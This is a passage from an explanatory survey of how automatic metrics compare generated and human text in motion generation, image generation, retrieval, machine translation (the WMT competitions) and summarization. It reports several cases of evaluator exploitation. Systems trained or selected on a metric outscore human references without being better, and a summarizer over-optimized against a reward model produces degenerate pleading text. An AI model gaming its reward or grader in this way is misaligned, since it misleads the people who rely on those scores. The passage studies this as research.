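MotionGPT3 has the highest R-Precision, followed by DiMo and then real motion. The raters ranked these three in the opposite order. MotionGPT, an older system with a score of 0.492, came last in both rankings.

With 200 independent judgments, the margin of error is about 7 points for the 60% result and 6 points for the 74% result, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either preference for real motion. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many raters took part. If a few people made most of the judgments, the uncertainty is larger, because one person's tastes would count many times.

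They were also ranking their own system, and a study that discredited R-Precision would help excuse DiMo's lower score. This is a good reason to treat DiMo's lead over MotionGPT3 with caution, but it matters less for the comparison with real motion, which DiMo lost.

It's less clear what the raters were responding to. They were supposed to judge how well each motion fit the text, but people may find it hard to choose a jerky animation over a smooth one, even if the jerky one follows the instructions better. DiMo's motions are also closer to real motion on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the distribution of generated motions with that of real ones. DiMo scores 0.047 and MotionGPT3 scores 0.208, where lower is better. If raters favored natural movement, they would have produced the same ranking. In that case, R-Precision could accurately measure how closely MotionGPT3 follows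 the text and still be a poor guide to which animation people prefer. Asking raters about realism and fit separately could settle this.

Few human studies in this field include real motion. *FlowCoMotion* (2026) reports that 52.3% of participants chose its motions as the best match to the text, but the alternatives came from three other systems. Such a study can show which system is better, but not whether any of them matches real human motion.

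An earlier study, *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (2023), compared metrics with human ratings of 1,400 motions and concluded that R-Precision was reliable for judging models, though it recommended against relying on it alone. It also cautioned that future systems might make different kinds of errors. The two studies are consistent, since a metric can rank weak systems correctly but fail once systems are good enough to compete with real recordings.

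### Why an evaluator might prefer a generated motion

Zhang and colleagues think the evaluator recognizes motions like those in its training data and does worse on unfamiliar ones. A real person in the test set may walk with an odd gait or pause halfway through. A generator trained on the same data as the evaluator tends to produce a more typical walk, which the evaluator matches more easily to the word "walks".

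This resembles the consensus effect that favors bland image captions. The way HumanML3D was made may add to it. Annotators watched existing recordings and described them, inevitably leaving out details that the real motions contain. A generator works only from the description, so it is less likely to add details that would move the motion's vector away from the text's.

Wang and colleagues weren't testing this idea, but their results offer some support for it. Their system compresses motions into a limited set of codes and then reconstructs them. The reconstructions can't contain any information about the performances that the originals lacked, and their joints were off by an average of 24 millimeters. Yet the evaluator placed the reconstructions closer to their descriptions, at an average vector distance of 2.934, compared with 2.974 for the originals. R-Precision was 0.511 for both, so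 the effect is small. Compression probably smooths away some of the peculiarities of individual performances, including in the redundant numbers that viewers never see.

Developers can also train for text matching directly. Chen and colleagues trained their own pair of text and motion encoders, then rewarded RawMo during training for motions that these encoders matched to the right description. This raised R-Precision from 0.583 to 0.615. The encoders were separate from the ones used for grading, but they were trained on the same dataset in a similar way, so they may share some of the evaluator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues applied the reward only in the early, noisy stages of generation. When they applied it at every stage, R-Precision rose to 0.620, but the motions became less realistic, with FID under a second evaluator worsening from 0.028 to 0.049.

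However, RawMo had already scored well above real motion without this reward, and a similar reward doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues trained DiMo with encoders built much like the evaluator's, its R-Precision went from 0.528 to 0.526. They left this version out of their main results to keep training and evaluation clearly separate.

### Adding a second evaluator

Some papers now also grade motions with a second evaluator. If generated motions outscore real ones because of one evaluator's quirks, their lead should shrink or disappear under another.

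That happened to MoMask when Wang and colleagues used TMR, a newer pair of text and motion encoders. MoMask scored higher than real motion on R-Precision (0.521 to 0.511), but the two were almost level on TMR's average similarity score (0.531 and 0.530). Similarity was above 0.7 for 30.5% of real motions and 28.9% of MoMask's.

To address this, Meng and colleagues trained an evaluator that uses only the 67 numbers needed to draw the figure. The leading systems score lower under it, with MoMask dropping from 0.521 to 0.490 and RawMo from 0.615 to 0.584. RawMo still ranks first among the systems Chen and colleagues compare, so its advantage over the others doesn't depend on the redundant numbers. But their table doesn't include a score for real motion under this evaluator, so it can't show whether RawMo still scores higher than real motion.

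In *RoleMotion*, the lead does survive, even though the descriptions are more detailed and the evaluator is stronger. Peng and colleagues also made the test harder by using pools of 256 descriptions instead of 32. Real motion scored 0.802. Four of the systems they tested scored higher:

| Motions | Top-1 R-Precision (pool of 256) | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| TMR, used as a generator | 0.865 | 0.063 |
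| MotionDiffuse | 0.852 | 0.177 |
| StableMoFusion | 0.846 | 0.197 |
| MDM | 0.809 | 0.201 |
| Real recordings | 0.802 | – |
| MLD | 0.709 | 1.471 |

This result suggests that vague captions or an outdated evaluator are not enough to explain why generated motions outscore the human references. TMR scored highest, but Peng and colleagues modeled their evaluator's training on TMR's, so the two may have learned the same features. The shared method can't be the whole explanation, since MotionDiffuse scored nearly as high without it.

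The last column measures how much a system's motions differ when it gets the same description several times. The four systems that beat real motion produced almost the same motion each time, while MLD varied much more and scored lower. One would expect this if the evaluator favors typical motions. The pattern is weaker on HumanML3D, where MoTe scores 0.548 while producing quite varied motions. Another possible explanation is that the four systems follow *RoleMotion*'s detailed instructions more clearly than the actors did. We can't rule this out without human ratings.

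### Images graded by the encoders that trained them

Text-to-image researchers ran into this problem earlier, and the cause was easier to find there. AttnGAN, a 2017 image generator, came with a pair of encoders that measured how well an image fit its caption. Its developers used these encoders both to train the generator and to compute R-Precision with pools of 100 captions. Several later systems did the same.

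Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2020), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, also graded real COCO photographs this way. The photographs scored about 69%, while several generators scored above 80%. The generated images were much worse than their scores suggest, and often had objects that a viewer would struggle to recognize. Hinz and colleagues suspected that the generators had overfitted to the metric, because the same encoders were used in both training and grading.

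Another proposed test uses an object detector to look for the things named in the caption. The detector found the named object in about 80% of the real photographs but only about half of the images from the best generator, which put the real photographs back in first place. The detector makes mistakes too, but the generators hadn't trained on its output.

*Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Park, Azadi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether generators could handle unfamiliar combinations, such as a color and a flower part that never appeared together in training. It kept R-Precision but replaced the usual encoders with CLIP. The CLIP-based version agreed better with human judgments than the usual one.

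CLIP could serve as a held-out evaluator only while developers didn't use it to make the images. Later in 2021, *GLIDE*, by Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, compared two ways of steering an image generator. One used CLIP to push each image toward its caption, and the other relied on the generator's own response to the caption. Steering with CLIP could raise the CLIP score further, but people preferred the images made with the second method. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the CLIP-steered images were partly fooling the CLIP model used to score them.

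### Search engines and machine-written passages

Neural search systems work much like an R-Precision evaluator. A retriever encodes the query and passages as vectors, then ranks the passages by how close they are to the query. Its score is meant to predict which passages people would find relevant. If it ranks machine-written text higher, human writers may lose readers even when their work is just as good.

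Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took collections of human-written passages and had language models, including Llama 2 and ChatGPT, rewrite each passage without changing its meaning. They then mixed the two versions and ran the same queries on the combined collection. Each relevant human passage had a machine-written version that should have been equally relevant, so an unbiased retriever would have ranked the human version higher about half the time.

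The neural retrievers tended to rank the machine-written version first, which Dai and colleagues called "source bias". They also found this bias in rerankers, the slower models that search systems use to reorder the top results. Older methods that count shared words, such as BM25, didn't show it and sometimes favored the human text. When people compared the two versions, they mostly judged them equally relevant.

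Nobody had trained or selected the rewritten passages to please a retriever. The language models received a request to rewrite a text and had no access to the retriever's scores. The result therefore can't come from evaluator exploitation in the way that the AttnGAN encoders' results could. It is closer to the constant bonus for machine style in the earlier equation for score, quality and error. (Judge models can have a related bias, self-preference.)

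Even a small bonus can have a large effect when two passages say nearly the same thing. Suppose that the retriever adds a bonus *b* to machine-written text, and that the scores of two twins otherwise differ by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *d*. The machine version then ranks higher with probability

$$P(\text{machine first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{d}\right)$$

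where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the bonus is half as large as *d*, the machine version wins 69% of the time. If the rewriting is more faithful and *d* falls by half, the same bonus wins 84% of the time. So the share of wins in an experiment with twins exaggerates how much the bias would matter between passages that differ greatly in relevance. But it is a reasonable guide to what would happen if people filled the web with rewritten copies of existing pages.

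Haoyu Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed a cause in *Perplexity Trap*. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to choose probable words. Neural retrievers are generally built from language models. According to *Perplexity Trap*, they learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance, even though it is a poor guide to whether a passage answers the query.

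To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Higher temperatures gave passages with similar meaning but higher perplexity, and retrievers tended to give those passages lower relevance scores. This is better evidence than a comparison of human and machine text, because a machine wrote every passage and mainly the word choice changed. But higher temperatures can also make writing less clear, so the passages may not have been equally good.

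The paper also offers a mathematical explanation for the bias. Training changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors, and the researchers argue that the directions for predicting words and for retrieving passages are positively correlated. A model that gets better at one task therefore tends to carry over features from the other. Their correction estimates perplexity's effect on a retriever's scores and subtracts it before ranking, which reduced the bias without retraining the retriever.

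Researchers still disagree about how to describe the effect. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2025) conclude that word-matching methods are not inherently biased toward either source, and rank passages higher when their words are distributed like those in the query. The perplexity explanation similarly implies that, with neural retrievers, a person who wrote very predictable prose should get the same advantage as a machine. If so, "source bias" is a bias toward a style that machines use more often.

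*Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that models that search for images using text also tend to rank AI-generated images above real ones, even when the generated images are no more relevant to the query. Adding AI-generated images to the models' training data strengthened this preference. As such images spread online, developers who train search models on web data could strengthen the bias unintentionally.

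## Machine translation: metric rankings and professional annotators

Translation researchers can check their metrics against an unusually large number of human judgments. Every year the WMT competition has bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators, grade human and machine translations of the same texts. In 2025, one system came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that annotators graded. On a 100-point scale, the annotators scored it 6 points above the human translation into Chinese but 75 points below the one into Egyptian Arabic.

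The system's developers had trained it on metrics much like those used in the ranking. Developers can similarly optimize output for a metric without training, by generating many drafts and selecting the one that scores highest.

### Letting a metric choose

A translation model can write its output by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. It can also sample many translations of the same text and leave the choice to a metric. The simpler way to do this is quality-estimation (QE) reranking, named after the translation field's term for reference-free scoring. The metric *q* scores each candidate *h* in the set *H* against the source text *x*, and the system submits the one with the highest score:

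$$\hat{h}_{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ q(x, h)$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric, even though a new text has no reference. The candidates stand in for one:

1. Sample *n* candidates.
2. Score each candidate against all the candidates in turn, as if each of those were the human reference.
3. Average each candidate's scores.
4. Submit the candidate with the highest average.

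If *u* is the metric, the choice is

$$\hat{h}_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h' \in H} u(h, h')$$

With 128 candidates, step 2 takes more than 16,000 comparisons for a single text. MBR decoding then picks the candidate most like the others, so it relies by design on the same consensus effect that favors bland image captions.

QE reranking is a small-scale version of the direct search for high-scoring outputs that Deutsch and colleagues warned about. They argued that using a reference-free metric is grading one text generator with another, which can put good human text at a disadvantage, as in the hangover example. They recommended using such metrics to diagnose a system's behavior and other methods to measure progress. They collected no new human ratings, so they couldn't show how professionals would grade the translations such a search finds.

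### How annotators score a translation

Researchers now mostly ask annotators to find errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error and label its type and severity. Under the usual weights, most minor errors add 1 point to the score and most major errors add 5, up to a maximum of 25, so lower scores are better.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) takes less work. Annotators mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Marking the errors first is supposed to make the score more reliable than one based on a general impression. Neither method needs a human reference, so annotators can grade a human translation the same way they grade a system's.

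### A controlled test with 128 candidates

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether using metrics to choose among translations produces ones that people rate higher. They sampled 128 translations of each text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with 17 metrics and many combinations of those metrics. Earlier researchers had assumed that they could evaluate the chosen translations fairly with any metric they had not used to choose them.

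Average scores over 14 language pairs show how far the effect of one metric spreads to others:

| How the translation was chosen | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 18.1 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 17.6 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 18.5 |
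| Ensemble of metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 25.7 |

As expected, each metric's highest score went to the translations selected with that metric. But selecting with MetricX also raised scores on XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi, which were not used in that selection. Someone who treated those two as held-out evaluators would have concluded that the translations had improved. The score on BLEU, a word-matching metric, fell by almost a third.

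Raters used MQM, a professional-style error-scoring method, on 400 passages for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater graded every version of a passage. Translations chosen with any of the eight single metrics tested were not generally better than greedy ones. In four cases the raters scored the chosen translations significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX for Chinese–English and reranking with MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam. Overall, raters scored translations chosen with MetricX-QE lower than greedy ones, though they scored higher on six other learned metrics.

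In one example, a Chinese customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave a slightly awkward but accurate translation: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, but MetricX scored it 0.26, well ahead of the greedy version's 0.66 (lower is better), and XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000.

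Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR is prone to this mistake because MetricX compares candidates only with each other, not with the source. If many of the 128 samples contain the same fluent error, they raise each other's scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because QE reranking uses the source and also failed to improve on greedy decoding.

A weak relationship between the metrics and quality probably matters too. In the English–German test, MBR scores from MetricX had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the raters' scores. If scores and quality are normally distributed, choosing the best of 128 samples raises quality by 2.59 standard deviations times the correlation, or about a third of a standard deviation above the average sample. The greedy translation isn't an average sample, though. It follows the model's most probable words, so it may already be better than the sample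 the metric picks. (The correlation comes from translations that metrics had already selected, so it could be higher across all 128.)

### Why the ensemble did better

The most successful method combined about ten metrics. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system submitted the candidate with the best average rank. Raters scored this ensemble significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and best of all methods in every language pair except English–Hindi. Kovacs and colleagues think it works because different metrics have different biases. In the shipping example, CometKiwi and COMET22 both scored the out-of-stock translation lower than the greedy one, which helped keep the ensemble from choosing it.

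The ensemble's success also weakens the case for checking one learned metric with another. Raters preferred the ensemble's translations to those chosen with MetricX alone, but XCOMET-XXL, which wasn't in the ensemble, scored the ensemble's translations slightly lower on average. A developer using XCOMET-XXL to decide between the two methods would have had no reason to choose the ensemble. The comparison is rough, since the metric averages cover 14 language pairs and the ratings cover six.

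Earlier studies had found that a single metric was enough. In 2022, Freitag and colleagues reported that human raters preferred translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT, another learned metric, to those from ordinary decoding. In 2024, Kovacs and colleagues, including Freitag, attributed the change mainly to better translation models. Older models often wrote awkwardly, and choosing drafts with a metric made the output more fluent. Language models now write fluently without this help, so there is less to gain and the metric's mistakes matter more. In the Chinese user reviews, for instance, choosing with MetricX cut the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. They also considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text had made the metrics less reliable, but found no clear pattern across news, reviews, speech and social media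 posts.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by repeating the experiment with an older model. The study also used one rater per translation and tried only one number of samples, so it can't show at what point over-optimization begins.

The raters also scored greedy decoding better than the professional references in all six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues leave open whether Gemini had reached human quality or the references were poor. They already knew of poor references in at least one test set, having replaced the official Chinese–English translations because of errors. However, the references had fewer error points than greedy decoding in three of the seven types of text in the German and Chinese tests: user reviews in both language pairs, and Chinese manuals.

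### The 2025 competition

WMT receives too many systems for annotators to grade them all, so in 2025 the organizers used an automatic ranking to choose among them. For most languages, the ranking combined five scores. Two came from the reference-based metrics MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, and one from the reference-free metric CometKiwi-XL. The other two came from GPT-4.1 and Command A, judge models that used a prompt called GEMBA to grade translations without a reference.

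The automatic ranking shows which systems scored highest, but it can't show by itself that a system outscored people, because it leaves out the human translation, which two of the metrics use as their reference. The annotators' scores show how the top systems compare with the human translators.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a relatively small system with 7 billion parameters, led the automatic ranking in every pair except English–Bhojpuri. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that its training explains the lead. Its developers used reinforcement learning with rewards from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the ranking, and from GEMBA with a different judge model, DeepSeek V3. The competition's evaluators were therefore closely related to the ones used in training, as in the 128-candidate experiment, where the metrics gave misleading scores. The organizers had expected this kind of problem. When they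 released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that the results might favor systems that use MBR or QE reranking and promised that human scores would replace them.

The annotators' average ESA scores for translations from English include these:

| Target language | Human translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
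| Russian | 70.5 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in 14 language pairs that also had a human translation. The annotators scored it higher on average than the human translation in seven of them and lower in the other seven. A first place in the automatic ranking was therefore almost useless for telling whether the system had beaten the human translators.

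Annotators still ranked it first among the smaller, openly released systems in 10 language pairs. Training on metrics may well have improved it, but WMT had no version without that training for comparison, so we can't tell how much of its high ranking came from evaluator exploitation. Annotators placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, although its automatic score was usually worse.

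### What went wrong in Egyptian Arabic

The Egyptian Arabic result looks at first like an extreme case of evaluator exploitation. But other systems failed in the same way:

| System | Automatic score (1 is best) | Annotators' score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| CommandA-WMT | 4.1 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 |
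| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| Human translation | – | 78.5 |

The four systems at the top of this table also did well in other languages. For example, annotators ranked Algharb first for English–Chinese. The systems are therefore unlikely to be poor translators in general, and a shared mistake is a better explanation.

The most likely explanation is that they wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language used across the Arab world, instead of Egyptian Arabic, the dialect the task required. The two differ considerably. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to make this mistake, though they don't say which ones. A metric that isn't given the target language can easily miss it, because the translation may be fluent and keep the meaning.

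The annotation records fit this explanation. The three annotators agreed more closely than those for any other language pair (a correlation of 0.96), which suggests that something obvious separated good translations from bad ones. They also marked only about 1.7 errors per passage, compared with 3.8 for Estonian, even though most systems scored far higher in Estonian. Annotators who reject a whole text for being in the wrong dialect would have little reason to mark its individual errors.

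Metric training can't be the only cause, because weaker general models such as Aya Expanse 8B also scored below 4. But tuning a model for translation may have made the problem worse. Annotators gave Command A, a general model, a score of 74.0. They gave CommandA-WMT, a version adapted for the competition, only 34.6, even though its automatic score was much better. One possible reason is that most Arabic translation data is in the standard language.

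The GEMBA prompt specified the expected language for the judge models, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first. Copying the source text is easier to detect. In a separate test, CometKiwi-XL gave untranslated text an average score of 0.23 and the human references 0.55.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in other languages. To build substitute references for the 2026 competition, the team had seven models produce translations in up to 26 configurations and selected among them by rank on two reference-free metrics. About 145 of the 3,277 selected documents were in the wrong language. For Kazakh, 51 of the 198 selections were in Russian, an unrelated language with far more text for models to learn from.

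They solved this by running a language identifier on each candidate and subtracting a penalty if it detected the wrong language. No wrong-language documents remained, and MetricX scores worsened by only about 0.05 points compared with the same method without the penalty. A system can therefore gain slightly on the metric by switching language, but its output is then useless to a reader who asked for Kazakh. The Arabic case is less severe, since many Egyptians read Standard Arabic. A score of 3.2 means the system failed at its task, but a reader who only wanted the information might still have found the translation useful.

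### When annotators mark down the human translation

Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. They ranked first alone in five pairs (into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese) and shared first place in translation into Korean. In the other nine pairs, annotators scored at least one system significantly higher than the human translation.

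Some of these references may be weak. They came from several agencies because different sponsors paid for different languages. The organizers also deliberately chose difficult source texts, and the translations did not necessarily get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would. By contrast, Ferstler and colleagues' readers, who mostly preferred the human versions, compared AI translations with published novels.

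The organizers tried to check the references with the same two judge models they used in the ranking. The Russian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic references received the three lowest average scores. Annotators also ranked the Russian reference poorly but put the other two first. Across the 13 pairs with judge scores, references that reached the annotators' top group averaged 78.0, and the rest averaged 77.4. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but such a small gap suggests judge models can't reliably identify a weak reference.

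The annotators' preferences also matter. For English–Serbian, where the human translation ranked sixth, a translation researcher re-graded 40 passages from nine of the translations. The researcher found some correct passages marked as errors and some obvious mistakes that the original annotators had missed. The researcher also counted words in passages that departed from the source but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These words made up about 4.2% of the human translation, 3.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and around 1% or less of GPT-4.1's. The researcher concluded that the official scores may have underrated the human translator, who in the second annotation looked comparable to Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1 but still clearly worse than Gemini.

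A different scoring procedure can also lower the human translation's rank. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators re-graded part of the English–Japanese test, where the human translation had officially come first with 89.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.8. The new method shows annotators several translations of a text together, so noticing an error in one helps them find it in another. With three translations shown together, the human version scored 81.3, below Gemini at 83.2 and Algharb at 82.6. It also ranked below both systems in the three other versions of the test, including one that showed a single translation at a time.

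The re-grading covered only 97 passages, and some of the gaps are small. But the official English–Japanese scores weren't very consistent either, since the correlation between annotators was just 0.28. It is safer to say that the best systems and the human translator were close in Japanese than that either won. The Icelandic result is more secure, because the human translation led by 10 points and the correlation between annotators was 0.69.

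### Changes in 2026

WMT (2026) changed its procedures for the October 2026 competition. The organizers planned not to release a preliminary automatic ranking and to have annotators grade every system except obviously broken ones. They also adopted side-by-side scoring. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the results paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

The human reference also has a smaller role. Many language pairs no longer have one, and for the rest the organizers encouraged translators to post-edit a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. This should save money and may catch errors that a translator working alone would make. But a system may score close to a post-edited reference because the reference began as similar machine output.

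Annotators' scores from the competition show that using metrics to choose references can lower their quality. Kanojia and colleagues entered their substitute references as a system. Where their method chose a translation by one of the strongest general models, annotators scored it within 2 points of the best systems. Where it chose one by an open model specialized in translation, the score was 14 to 17 points lower. Harder texts don't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups of texts. Gemini also supplied candidates, so better translations were probably available but not selected.

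Kanojia and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they tested the metrics on the 2025 annotations. Given two translations of a passage, the three metrics scored the annotators' preferred one higher only 56% to 58% of the time. The substitute references were still useful for comparing systems. Ranking 30 systems by how closely their wording matched the substitutes gave a correlation of 0.83 with the annotators' ranking, compared with 0.82 using human translations. One exception was GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the substitutes and matched them most closely, but ranked eighth with annotators.

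Some developers are replacing the older learned metrics with judge models. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation system from Cohere, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer agreed well with human evaluation, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade accuracy and fluency separately. Judge models may agree better with human evaluation for now, but developers can train on them too, as the makers of Shy-hunyuan-MT did.

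*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the competition's entries with a judge model that used no reference. Post-edited human translations had the best average rank of any entry, at 1.3, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The post-edited translations may be more polished. The judge may also give higher scores to translations that follow the source's structure closely, as machine translations tend to, than to the freer translations people write from scratch. To separate these explanations, annotators would need to grade both kinds of human translation of the same texts.

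## Summaries of news articles and forum posts

The WMT organizers pay translators to produce their references, but the best-known summarization datasets reuse text that people had written for other purposes. By 2020, people preferred some models' summaries to these references. But when researchers paid writers for new summaries of the same kind of news articles, the best model's summaries were only about as good as the writers'.

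### Where the references came from

The CNN/DailyMail dataset was first built to test reading comprehension. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail because both sites added bullet points to their stories. A model had to use the article to fill in a name removed from one of its bullet points. Later researchers used the same bullet points as reference summaries.

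Journalists often wrote the reference bullets for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a story about a technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference says that the robots have CCTV cameras for heads and names the artist who built them, but it doesn't mention the firm, the event or the dancing. Human graders gave it 3 out of 7.

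On average, these graders gave the references 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher (5.68) after an adjustment for length. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which a grader had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

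XSum has a different problem, which is that its references can contain true facts that no system could find in its input. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, took one-sentence answers to the question "What is the article about?" from BBC news stories. According to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), the dataset has 226,711 articles, and each reference is the journalist's introductory sentence. The system's input is the rest of the story, which may not repeat details from the introduction such as someone's full name or age.

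The third source is Reddit, where people often add a short version of a long post, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". One dataset has about 3 million of these. According to its Hugging Face page, some are true summaries, but others ask for help or give a conclusion. Nobody asked these users, or the journalists, for a summary that could replace the full text.

### Training on what people prefer

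Stiennon and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used Reddit posts to test whether a model could learn from people's preferences instead of from imitating references. They kept 123,169 posts with TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) and trained a summarizer in four steps:

1. Train a language model to imitate the TL;DRs.
2. Show hired labelers a post with two summaries, from models or the post's author, and ask which is better. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
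3. Train a reward model to predict these choices, and shift its scores so that the references average 0.
4. Train the summarizer by reinforcement learning to write summaries that get higher rewards.

The researchers repeated the later steps as they collected more comparisons. In step 4, the summarizer's full reward for writing summary *y* of post *x* was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

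Here *r* is the reward model's score, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the summarizer and the original imitation model assign to the summary. The second part penalizes summaries that the imitation model would rarely write. The logarithm's average over the summarizer's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the summarizer has moved from its starting point. The final models ended at divergences of 14 and 18 with β set to 0.05, so the penalty reduced their reward by an average of 0.7 and 0.9 points.

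Labelers preferred the summaries from the smaller final model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the references in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those from a much larger model, trained only to imitate TL;DRs, in 43%. For the larger final model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%.

Some of that lead came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries than the references. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues in effect fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the labelers' choices, with an added term for relative length:

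$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + \lambda \log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, *q* is a system's quality and λ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the preference that length doesn't explain. The larger model still won about 65% of the time.

This is good evidence of a real lead, since people read the summaries and chose between them. The labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries and only 23% of the references. But they were judging how well a summary would serve someone who couldn't read the post, which may not have been the poster's aim. They also had to mark down any statement that wasn't in the post. One reference was a student's TL;DR, which said that he and a girl had taken things slowly because of exams. His post mentioned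 the exams but didn't give them as the reason, and the TL;DR scored only 4 out of 7 for accuracy. The student presumably knew the reason, but the labelers couldn't check it.

The study also had no baseline of summaries that people wrote under the same instructions as the model. It showed that the model could beat Reddit users' own TL;DRs, but not that it could beat a careful person who was trying to meet the labelers' standard.

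### Pushing the same kind of reward further

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effects of optimizing a summarizer too strongly for reward. They trained several summarizers against an earlier version of the reward model, varying β so that some could move further from the imitation model than others. Labelers then compared the summaries with the references.

With light training, the summaries improved. With more, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries better and better, but the labelers liked them less. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. (Gao and colleagues later fitted formulas to curves of this kind.)

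The researchers printed summaries from a model that had reached a divergence of 250. One post was about a fridge that had been broken for a month. In the TL;DR, the poster complained that the landlord hadn't fixed it and asked what to do. The over-optimized summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". "Stubbornly postponees" also appeared in summaries of posts about learning gymnastics and about an unemployed person looking for work. Several other summaries contained the non-word "thoghtwise".

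These summaries still give a rough idea of each post, so the reward model's scores still depended on content. But it seems to have scored summaries higher for certain features, which the summarizer then added everywhere. Another of the paper's tests suggests why the summaries plead for help. The researchers took TL;DRs from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The small reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time. Many of the Reddit posts in the training data do ask for advice, so the model may have learned to give higher scores to summaries that end with a request.

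The reward models also favored longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score less than two-thirds of the time.

The penalty helps explain why the final models avoided this outcome. At a β of 0.05, a divergence of 250 would subtract 12.5 points from the reward, so the summarizer would need a very large gain in score to offset it. With a much smaller β, it could diverge that far with little penalty.

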